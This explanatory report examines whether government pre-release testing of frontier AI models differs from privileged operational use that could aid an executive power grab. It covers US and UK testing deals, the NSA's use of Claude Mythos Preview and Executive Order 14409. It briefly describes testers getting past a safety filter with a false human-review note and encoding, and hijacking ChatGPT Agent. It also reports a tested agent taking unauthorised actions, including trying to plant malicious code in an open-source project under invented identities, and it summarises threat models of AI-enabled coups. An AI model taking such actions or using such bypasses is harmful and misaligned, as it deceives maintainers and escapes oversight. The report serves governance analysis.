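# Does government testing of unreleased AI differ from privileged access to it?

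## What access have governments had to AI models before release?

Since 2024, leading AI companies have let government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom examine many of their most capable models before public release, to test for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Some people fear that a government that has the strongest AI before anyone else could use it to escape democratic checks. The question is whether access for testing also carries that risk, or whether it differs in kind from using an unreleased model for practical tasks.

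A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Pre-deployment testing* means examining a model before its release to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. *Privileged capability access* means being able to use a model for one's own purposes before others can, or when others cannot. *Operational use* means an agency's use of a model for its own work, such as defending networks, gathering intelligence or hacking adversaries. The feared outcome is an *executive power grab*, in which a head of government or senior officials take or keep power beyond legal limits. *Exclusive access*, in which only a few people can use capabilities that would help them seize power, would make such a power grab easier.

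Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Refusals hide the skills that testers want to measure, so developers often weaken or remove the trained refusals or filters in the version they supply for testing, called a *reduced-safeguard model*. That version would be just as useful to a government hacker, which blurs the line between testing a model and using it.

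### The agreements of 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Both were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Sixteen companies had already made looser voluntary commitments on safety. The new agreements went further, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic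 enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, because they let government staff review the models themselves.

NIST announced the memoranda without publishing them, and the full texts still do not seem to be public. NIST did not say how long before a release the institute would get a model, or which officials could handle it. It also did not mention any limit on what the government could do with a model besides testing it. This last omission matters most here, because nobody outside the parties can check whether the memoranda confine officials to evaluation. They may well do so, since a company has good commercial reasons to want such a clause.

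Britain had started a little earlier. At the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) took on that work. Dataconomy (2024) reported that OpenAI made a deal with AISI in June 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same month, after AISI had tested it. AISI shared the results with the American institute under a cooperation agreement.

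AISI is not a regulator and cannot demand a model or block a release, so its access depends on the companies' consent. It does have close links to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the cyber-defence arm of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These links put the people who first learn what a model can do in regular contact with people who might want to use it, but they are not evidence that GCHQ has used a model supplied for testing.

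### What a test involves

The two institutes ran their first joint pre-deployment test on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that November. Their technical report on the next joint test, of OpenAI's o1 (2024), describes the procedure in more detail. OpenAI gave the institutes access for a limited period to an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. Staff first tried their tests on a small set of practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed whatever had held the model back. They then ran the whole set, made further fixes and ran it again.

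Some tasks were questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps inside a sealed virtual computer. Experts also watched the model work and probed its limits. In one American test, staff gave o1 forty puzzles from public hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each and up to a hundred messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

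OpenAI received the findings before it released o1. Two weeks after the release, NIST published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. AISI withheld its biology results from the summary. The institutes also warned against reading the results as a verdict on whether o1 was safe to release.

Intelligence staff took part even then. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewed transcripts of o1's work and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how capable the model was. Reading transcripts is much more limited access than running the model. Running it would have offered little more, though, because the institutes found o1 roughly on a par with models that anyone could already use, apart from some extra skill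 at cryptography puzzles.

Over the next year the access grew deeper and lasted longer. On 12 September 2025 both companies described it. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company listed what it had given AISI for tests of its protections against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed
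- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users
- exemption from the system that bans suspicious accounts

Testing of OpenAI's models began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic gave testers about as much access. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it said that it supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and let testers see the live scores that its filters assigned to their attempts.

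The American team, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. At first the team thought the holes were useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product fixes, better enforcement and further training of the filters.

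At Anthropic, government testers got past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content. They also encoded the exchange so that the filter missed it, which gave them a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats a model's protections across many dangerous requests. Anthropic patched the first weakness but redesigned the filter's architecture in response to the second, because a patch would have stopped only that one exploit.

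Nearly all of this information comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose. NIST's account, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Still, the fixes are specific enough to be credible, and they show the testers reporting flaws so that the companies could fix them. A government hacker who finds a hole in a widely used product has a reason to keep it secret, but CAISI reported its attack immediately, giving up any chance to use it.

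By 2026, early access to the models had become much more valuable. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because of its skill at hacking. At first it gave the model only to *trusted partners*, organisations chosen to receive a restricted model before general release. AISI tested the model in two ways, which it described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

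The simpler tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills one at a time, but a real attack chains dozens of them together, so AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

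The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given network access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. Even so, it had obvious operational value, which o1 mostly lacked.

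Tests of such models can also affect the outside world, even when nobody intends to use the models. In later cyber tests, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a successor model. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

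Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Then, in September 2026, it declined to let AISI test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release, and AISI had no power to compel it. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that the decision caused concern within the British government. Why Anthropic refused is unclear. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test.

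### New names and a changing American role

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The American one became CAISI on 3 June. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. By March 2026, CAISI's listed aims included spreading American AI through the economy and tracking competition with China, according to a NIST presentation (2026).

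The testing changed less than the slogans did. In June, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI had stayed within NIST and become industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The companies continued to share models voluntarily. If anything, the narrower focus on security moved both bodies towards the subjects that most interest intelligence agencies and armed forces.

In the United States those agencies already had a formal role in the work. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings together experts from several departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed the initial members as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the NSA, the Department of Energy with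 ten of its national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce. It needed these members because a computer scientist at NIST cannot judge alone whether a model's advice on nuclear or biological weapons is any good. But the Pentagon office's job is to spread AI through the armed forces, and the NSA's job includes hacking, so both could also use a frontier model for their own work.

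On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under renegotiated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

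These terms bring testing nearer to privileged capability access than anything disclosed in 2024. It seems an intelligence officer may now run an unreleased model without its usual refusals on a classified computer and describe this as an evaluation, which may well be accurate. NIST did not say which agencies had done this, whether they must return the model afterwards, or whether the developer could see what they asked it to do. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

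CAISI also had little protection from politics. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier and which calls for a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. CAISI could keep testing models internally and working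 with other agencies, and two people familiar with its role told Transformer in July that it was doing so. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible".

The pause was either partial or short, because on 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The release offers some reassurance about CAISI's survival but little about openness, because a report on a public Chinese model doesn't help outsiders judge what officials have done with an unreleased American one.

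In autumn 2026 the body was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. It still does ordinary testing work. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI had developed with CAISSI, on subjects where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. But its official remit, according to NIST's page on CAISSI, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Treasury, CISA and the NSA are responsible for the classified measurements under the executive order.

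## Why might testing a model carry less risk of a power grab than using it?

### How exclusive access could lead to a power grab

A government that gets a frontier model early has a head start. That head start threatens democracy only if it helps officials overcome the people who would normally stop them. The fullest account of how this could happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research institute that works on AI strategy. The argument runs as follows:

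1. Few organisations can build frontier models. Rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover of AI development could leave only one or two.
2. Those organisations keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons design, from the public for safety reasons.
3. Access then narrows inside the organisations. Ordinary staff lose it as rules tighten or as AI takes over their work, but a chief executive can insist on unrestricted use, and a head of state can demand it on grounds of national security.
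4. The few people who still have access use the AI to take power, while courts, legislators and political rivals have nothing comparable to resist with.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI for political strategy, propaganda and surveillance, and selectively prosecutes opponents. He also stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. In another, a president opposed by the legislature hacks the army's robot soldiers and imposes martial law.

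Davidson explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a head of state who dismantles democracy from within usually faces a long struggle with the courts, the legislature and the opposition, and that powerful AI gives the leader a big strategic advantage if the other side cannot get it. If everyone had the same model, it would help both sides.

Forethought assumes that AI outperforms top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, including strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and that developers can run millions of copies. In April 2025, it considered such AI far beyond existing models.

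The models of 2026 have closed part of that gap, most clearly in hacking. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* described a less dramatic route to power. A small group gets early access to a model that is good at hacking, finds weak points in politically important infrastructure, and times an attack for an election or another crisis. The attack damages public trust and coordination between institutions, and the group uses its existing political or security connections to claim authority while defenders with weaker tools struggle to respond.

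The post argues that Mythos makes the first three steps (access, finding weaknesses and timing the attack) more plausible. But its evidence is about hacking and coding, and the later steps depend on allies and on how the public reacts. A commenter who claimed to be a hacker added that people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the break-in rarely decides the outcome. For now, a hacking model could help cause a crisis, but the plotters would still need many people to go along with them. Developers have released stronger models since May, so this may soon change.

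### Why the remedies point both ways

Forethought's proposals would give governments more access in some respects and less in others. Forethought wants both the executive and the legislature to have technical experts who can oversee AI companies. It also wants developers to share dangerous capabilities with auditors, AI safety institutes and both branches of government, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. But it wants companies to keep guardrail-free models, which testers often need, away from unauthorised users, including the company's own top executives. It suggests logging all use, requiring several people's permission, or not making such models at all, though this last option would make it harder to measure what a model can really do.

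These proposals are consistent if the danger is one group using a model unobserved. Forethought wants several independent bodies to have access to the model and several to monitor how it is used. For hacking, it wants the people who secure critical systems to get the capability first, while others check that they don't secretly exploit the flaws they find instead of fixing them.

Government testing only partly satisfies this. CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury all answer to the president, so giving a model to all three does not create an independent check. No known testing agreement gives Congress or the courts their own access.

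### What "access" can mean

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break access into three parts: which aspects of the model people can reach, what they may do with them, and which group they belong to. Public statements often specify none of these. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that this could mean using a company's service, running a model on government computers or receiving one for security testing.

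For the risk of a power grab, three arrangements matter most:

- **A query interface.** Testers send prompts and read the answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can log the prompts, limit their number and end the access.
- **A reduced-safeguard model.** Testers may use the same interface, but the model no longer refuses dangerous requests.
- **Possession of the weights.** The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has a copy can run it on any suitable hardware, retrain it and keep it indefinitely, without the developer seeing what they do.

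Researchers usually rank access by depth. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With "black-box" access, testers see only what the model produces. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. "White-box" access gives full access to the internals. Deeper access makes tests more accurate but exposes more of the developer's secrets.

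This ranking is a poor guide to political danger. Charnock and colleagues place access to models without trained refusals in the black-box category, the shallowest of the three, yet they warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. Someone planning a power grab would probably gain more from chatting with an unrestricted model than from studying the internals of a restricted one.

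The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has examined misuse more directly. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to various risks. For "weaponisation", which means using a model's capabilities to cause real-world harm, they rated querying the model as a medium risk and changing its internals as a high one. They also warned about access that continues after a test should have ended, and recommended login credentials that expire automatically.

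RUSI's report, which Google supported, covers testing by companies and independent researchers but not by government regulators. Many of its safeguards are contract terms, such as a duty to destroy data after testing. A company can enforce these terms more easily against a small testing firm than against an intelligence agency working on classified computers.

### Six features that separate testing from use

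The table below lists six features drawn from this research and from the testing arrangements so far. The list itself does not appear in any of the research above.

| Feature | Closer to testing | Closer to operational use |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A civilian evaluator with no operations of its own | An intelligence, military or police agency |
| Version | The planned public model, or a reduced-safeguard one on the developer's servers | A reduced-safeguard model or the weights on the agency's own computers |
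| Purpose | To measure the model's abilities and safeguards | To get the agency's work done |
| Computing power | Enough for a fixed set of tasks | Enough for thousands of copies working continuously |
| Lead over others | Days or weeks | Months, or no end date |
| Results | The developer and other outsiders see them | Only the agency sees them |

Purpose is the most obvious difference, but outsiders can rarely check it. They can more easily check the other five, which show up in contracts, usage logs and published reports. Who sees the results may be the most informative difference, because a tester produces information for other people to act on, while an operational agency usually keeps what it finds.

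Unfortunately, better testing often looks more like use. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had only a week to test each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. More time, more computing power and fewer safeguards help testers find dangers, but they would also help officials who wanted to use the model.

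The risk also depends on which agency is involved. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the NSA also uses frontier models.

### How much the amount of use matters

Testing a model can happen on a much smaller scale than using it. Suppose a testing body runs 20 copies of a model for 10 days, or 200 copy-days. An intelligence agency runs 5,000 copies of the same model for 30 days, or 150,000 copy-days. The agency gets 750 times as much work out of the model.

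That difference matters for any part of a power grab that needs a lot of labour, such as reading millions of private messages, writing propaganda for individual voters or replacing civil servants who would refuse illegal orders. Forethought counts computing power as a separate source of exclusive access, because people with access to the same model still have unequal power if only a few can afford to run it at full strength. If copy-days were the only measure of risk, the test in the example would seem almost harmless.

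This comparison doesn't hold for software flaws. Suppose that on the fourth day, one of the tester's 20 copies finds an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system, having used at most four copy-days. After the test ends and the developer cuts off access, the tester can still use the flaw until someone else finds and fixes it. The self-described hacker who commented on the forum post also pointed out that exploits, the methods attackers use to take advantage of such flaws, become more valuable while they stay private. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, limits how long its findings stay private by giving companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

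The danger therefore depends heavily on what testers have the model attack. If it breaks into a simulated network like the one AISI used to test Mythos Preview, the tester learns about the model but gains little that would work elsewhere. If it attacks real software, it may find a flaw that the tester could use as a weapon. The danger then depends mostly on whether the tester must report the flaw, as CAISI did with those it found in ChatGPT Agent.

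### Does the difference hold up?

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes the kind of testing that is easiest to defend. Companies would voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model made serious cyberattacks more likely, it would tell CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. CISA could then fund help for state and local governments, companies and others who needed to protect their systems. Ball and Frazier point out that developers today may know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against it.

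In this plan, a civilian office holds the model briefly and shares what it learns with many defenders, so the knowledge is less exclusive. The companies could also stop cooperating if officials abused the arrangement. The political struggle that Davidson describes often lasts for years, so a few weeks with a model that the public will soon have would not help an aspiring autocrat much, except through any secret flaws the model had found.

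One argument against a real difference is that a test and an operation can begin with the same action. Asking an unrestricted model to break into a real operating system measures its hacking skill, but an attack would start the same way. Only what the official does next shows which it was, and in a classified setting hardly anyone can see that. Forethought accepts that offensive and defensive hacking are hard to tell apart, so it wants several people to review the logs rather than relying on the model to refuse.

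Short head starts can also add up. If a company released a better model every 60 days and gave each one to the government 30 days early, officials would be ahead of the public half the time. Early access from several companies could make the lead almost continuous. Forethought warns that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could create an enormous gap in capability.

Today's officials also can't promise how later ones will behave. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions will inevitably become a political tool for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, particularly for voluntary testing, since a company can stop supplying its models. But once officials have secure computers, trained staff and a routine for receiving unreleased models, a later government would only have to change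 how the models are used.

The arguments for a difference between testing and use are strongest when a civilian agency runs small tests on simulated targets and outsiders can see the results. They are much weaker when an agency that also hacks foreign networks runs a classified test on real software.

### What if only the companies had the models?

Keeping governments away from unreleased models would still leave the companies with exclusive access. Forethought considers power grabs by company executives as well as by heads of state, and one concern in the forum post is that Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves. Competition helps somewhat, since several companies with similar models can keep one another in check, but none of them is accountable to voters.

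The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* takes this argument furthest. The institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, is concerned about "undisclosed models", which only a company's own staff know about and can use. It estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. The executive order's testing programme covers models that companies plan to release outside, and it is unclear whether officials can also examine those still under development. The institute fears that foreign spies could steal an undisclosed model or that an employee could misuse one. It argues that agencies able to strengthen the country's defences, such as the NSA and the Treasury, should have the best hacking capabilities before they spread. It offers three options:

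1. Officials could read the existing voluntary programme as covering any model that matches or beats its developer's best on the government's classified tests, even if it is unfinished.
2. The president could require leading companies to give such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies immediately.
3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their undisclosed models' abilities and weaknesses and the computing power devoted to them. The president could make this voluntary or compulsory.

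The second option would be privileged capability access, because agencies could use the models for their own defensive work before anyone else outside the companies had them. Ball and Frazier doubt that existing law lets a president compel companies to hand models over. Under the third option, officials would learn what exists without getting the model, though they would have to trust the companies' figures. The institute does not discuss whether the government itself might misuse the models.

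OpenAI proposes a different plan for government oversight in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), arguing that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules for frontier AI. It wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they responded. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models that companies use internally.

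The plan suits OpenAI, since developers would still make the final decision on releases and federal law would override state laws on the same risks. But it would address much of the worry about undisclosed models without giving those models to an intelligence agency, because the assessors could check a company's claims and report to CAISI. Its weakness is that CAISI would also get classified computers and help from national security staff, whose agencies have other uses for the models.

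## Has access for testing stayed separate from government use?

### How the NSA got Claude Mythos Preview

The NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic announcing it in April 2026, although the public had no access to the model. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources for this, one of whom said that use had spread more widely in the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own networks for flaws.

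The news was surprising because the department had moved to cut Anthropic off in February, calling it a "supply chain risk". The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It remains unclear whether the NSA accepted the limit on surveillance in order to get Mythos. This matters because mass surveillance would be very useful in an executive power grab.

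The NSA probably got the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, rather than through testing. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations under the programme and had named only 12 of them. One of Axios' sources said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, also placed the NSA among the original 40. CAISI was reportedly testing the model at the same time, but separately. The evidence that the NSA got access through Glasswing is weak because it may all come from one anonymous source, but nothing public contradicts it.

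In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber work. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff use the model and adapt it for "specialized applications". The newspaper's sources expected the model to help the NSA get into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations.

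According to Curry, the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses. The second step was operational use, because the NSA was using the model to test Microsoft's software rather than testing the model itself. It is unknown whether the NSA told Microsoft about any flaws it found or kept them for its own use.

At least three of the six features had therefore moved towards operational use. The user was an intelligence agency, it was doing its own work, and its lead over the public had no end date. The engineers' work may also have changed the version. Outsiders have not seen the results, and the amount of computing power is unknown. However, the other Glasswing partners also had early access, and in June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in 15 countries.

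Testing took place alongside this use but does not seem to have caused it. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had set up Glasswing to help defenders fix their systems, and within about two months one partner was reportedly using the model for attack. A rule that covered only testing would not have applied to that use.

Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported in April that CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, did not have access to the model, though Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. The reason is unclear, but CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the administration was shifting influence over cyber policy to the National Cyber Director in the White House. The director and the Treasury were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. The NSA got the model before CISA did, whereas Forethought wanted the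 people who secure critical systems to get hacking capabilities first.

Testing and use may be more directly linked in Britain. Axios wrote that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could access Mythos through AISI. If so, an intelligence service got a restricted model through a testing body. None of the American reports describe such a case. But Axios neither named nor quoted the British agency, and no public statement from GCHQ or its National Cyber Security Centre seems to confirm the claim. "Access" could also mean anything from reading AISI's results to running the model on real targets.

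The British government wants to use such models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is exploring how frontier AI could defend government systems. Its case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, refers to AISI's evaluations of Mythos and other models. This suggests AISI's findings help defenders understand what the models can do, which is a normal purpose of testing. The case study does not show that the centre got a model from AISI.

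### What Executive Order 14409 allows

The NSA got Mythos through a private arrangement with Anthropic. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created an official route to early access and put testing and use in the same document. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main parts:

- The NSA's director decides which models are covered frontier models, using a classified process for measuring their hacking ability.
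- Developers can give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government work together to choose those partners.

The agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

The 30 days of access are subject to requirements on "use", confidentiality, cybersecurity and other matters. The order does not specify which uses those requirements should permit. They could limit agencies to testing or let the NSA use a model in its operations from the first day. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that objected would presumably have to rely on a separate agreement with the government.

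The phrase "other trusted partners" hints that the drafters saw the government as a trusted partner too. Partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which means using the models. The word "other" is weak evidence on its own, but section 2 of the order also suggests that the drafters had government use in mind. It tells CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute fixes. These uses are all defensive, and the order neither authorises nor forbids offensive use of a model that an agency has received for review.

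The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 30 days as time for agencies to "probe models for offensive and defensive cyber applications". An NSA analyst could do this to learn how criminals might use the model or how the NSA might use it, and the two inquiries would look much the same.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June made explicit that the government wants to use frontier models in its operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are controllable and operate within the law. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a directive of the same date, apparently the same document,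 that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. This could remove an important check, since officials could not simply reinterpret a limit like Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance.

The early-access scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Companies have less choice about the NSA's assessment. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, says companies can decline the program but not the label.

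An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, saying that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The lobbying firm BGR said that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Apart from the shorter period, it found the signed order much the same as the draft. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, welcomed the change because companies could comply without delaying releases. If a better model came out every 60 days, a 90-day preview would have kept officials ahead of the public permanently, rather than half the time under the signed order.

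The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to design by 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September the big AI companies had read it, but the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret, and it does not seem to have been published since.

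The most important rule, on what officials may do with a model during those 30 days, may therefore be in a document that voters cannot read. The 2024 memoranda had the same problem, but they covered a small civilian office and much weaker models. The order changes the agencies in charge and gives them earlier access than even the trusted partners. It also makes the results less open, since the NSA's assessments are classified and the government shares them with developers only "as appropriate". The order does not define the purpose of the access or mention computing power or reduced safeguards.

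This is the American arrangement in which testing could most easily turn into use, though there is no public evidence that it has. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks whether a cyber review really needs 30 days or whether that was "simply the period that proved negotiable". She also asks whether agencies' access covers only the capability under review, and whether a developer can revoke it. The answers, which are still not public, would help to show whether the scheme is for testing.

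### Deciding who else gets a model

Officials can also make access to a model more exclusive by deciding who else may have it, even if they don't run the model themselves. They began doing this in June 2026.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. This export control covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. The company said the government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them discover and potentially exploit software flaws.

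The government first let Mythos 5 return on a limited basis, and by 1 July it had lifted the restrictions. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Fable 5 became widely available, but only select US organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. OpenAI accepted similar limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it temporarily offered only to customers approved by the government. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model and did so at the White House's request.

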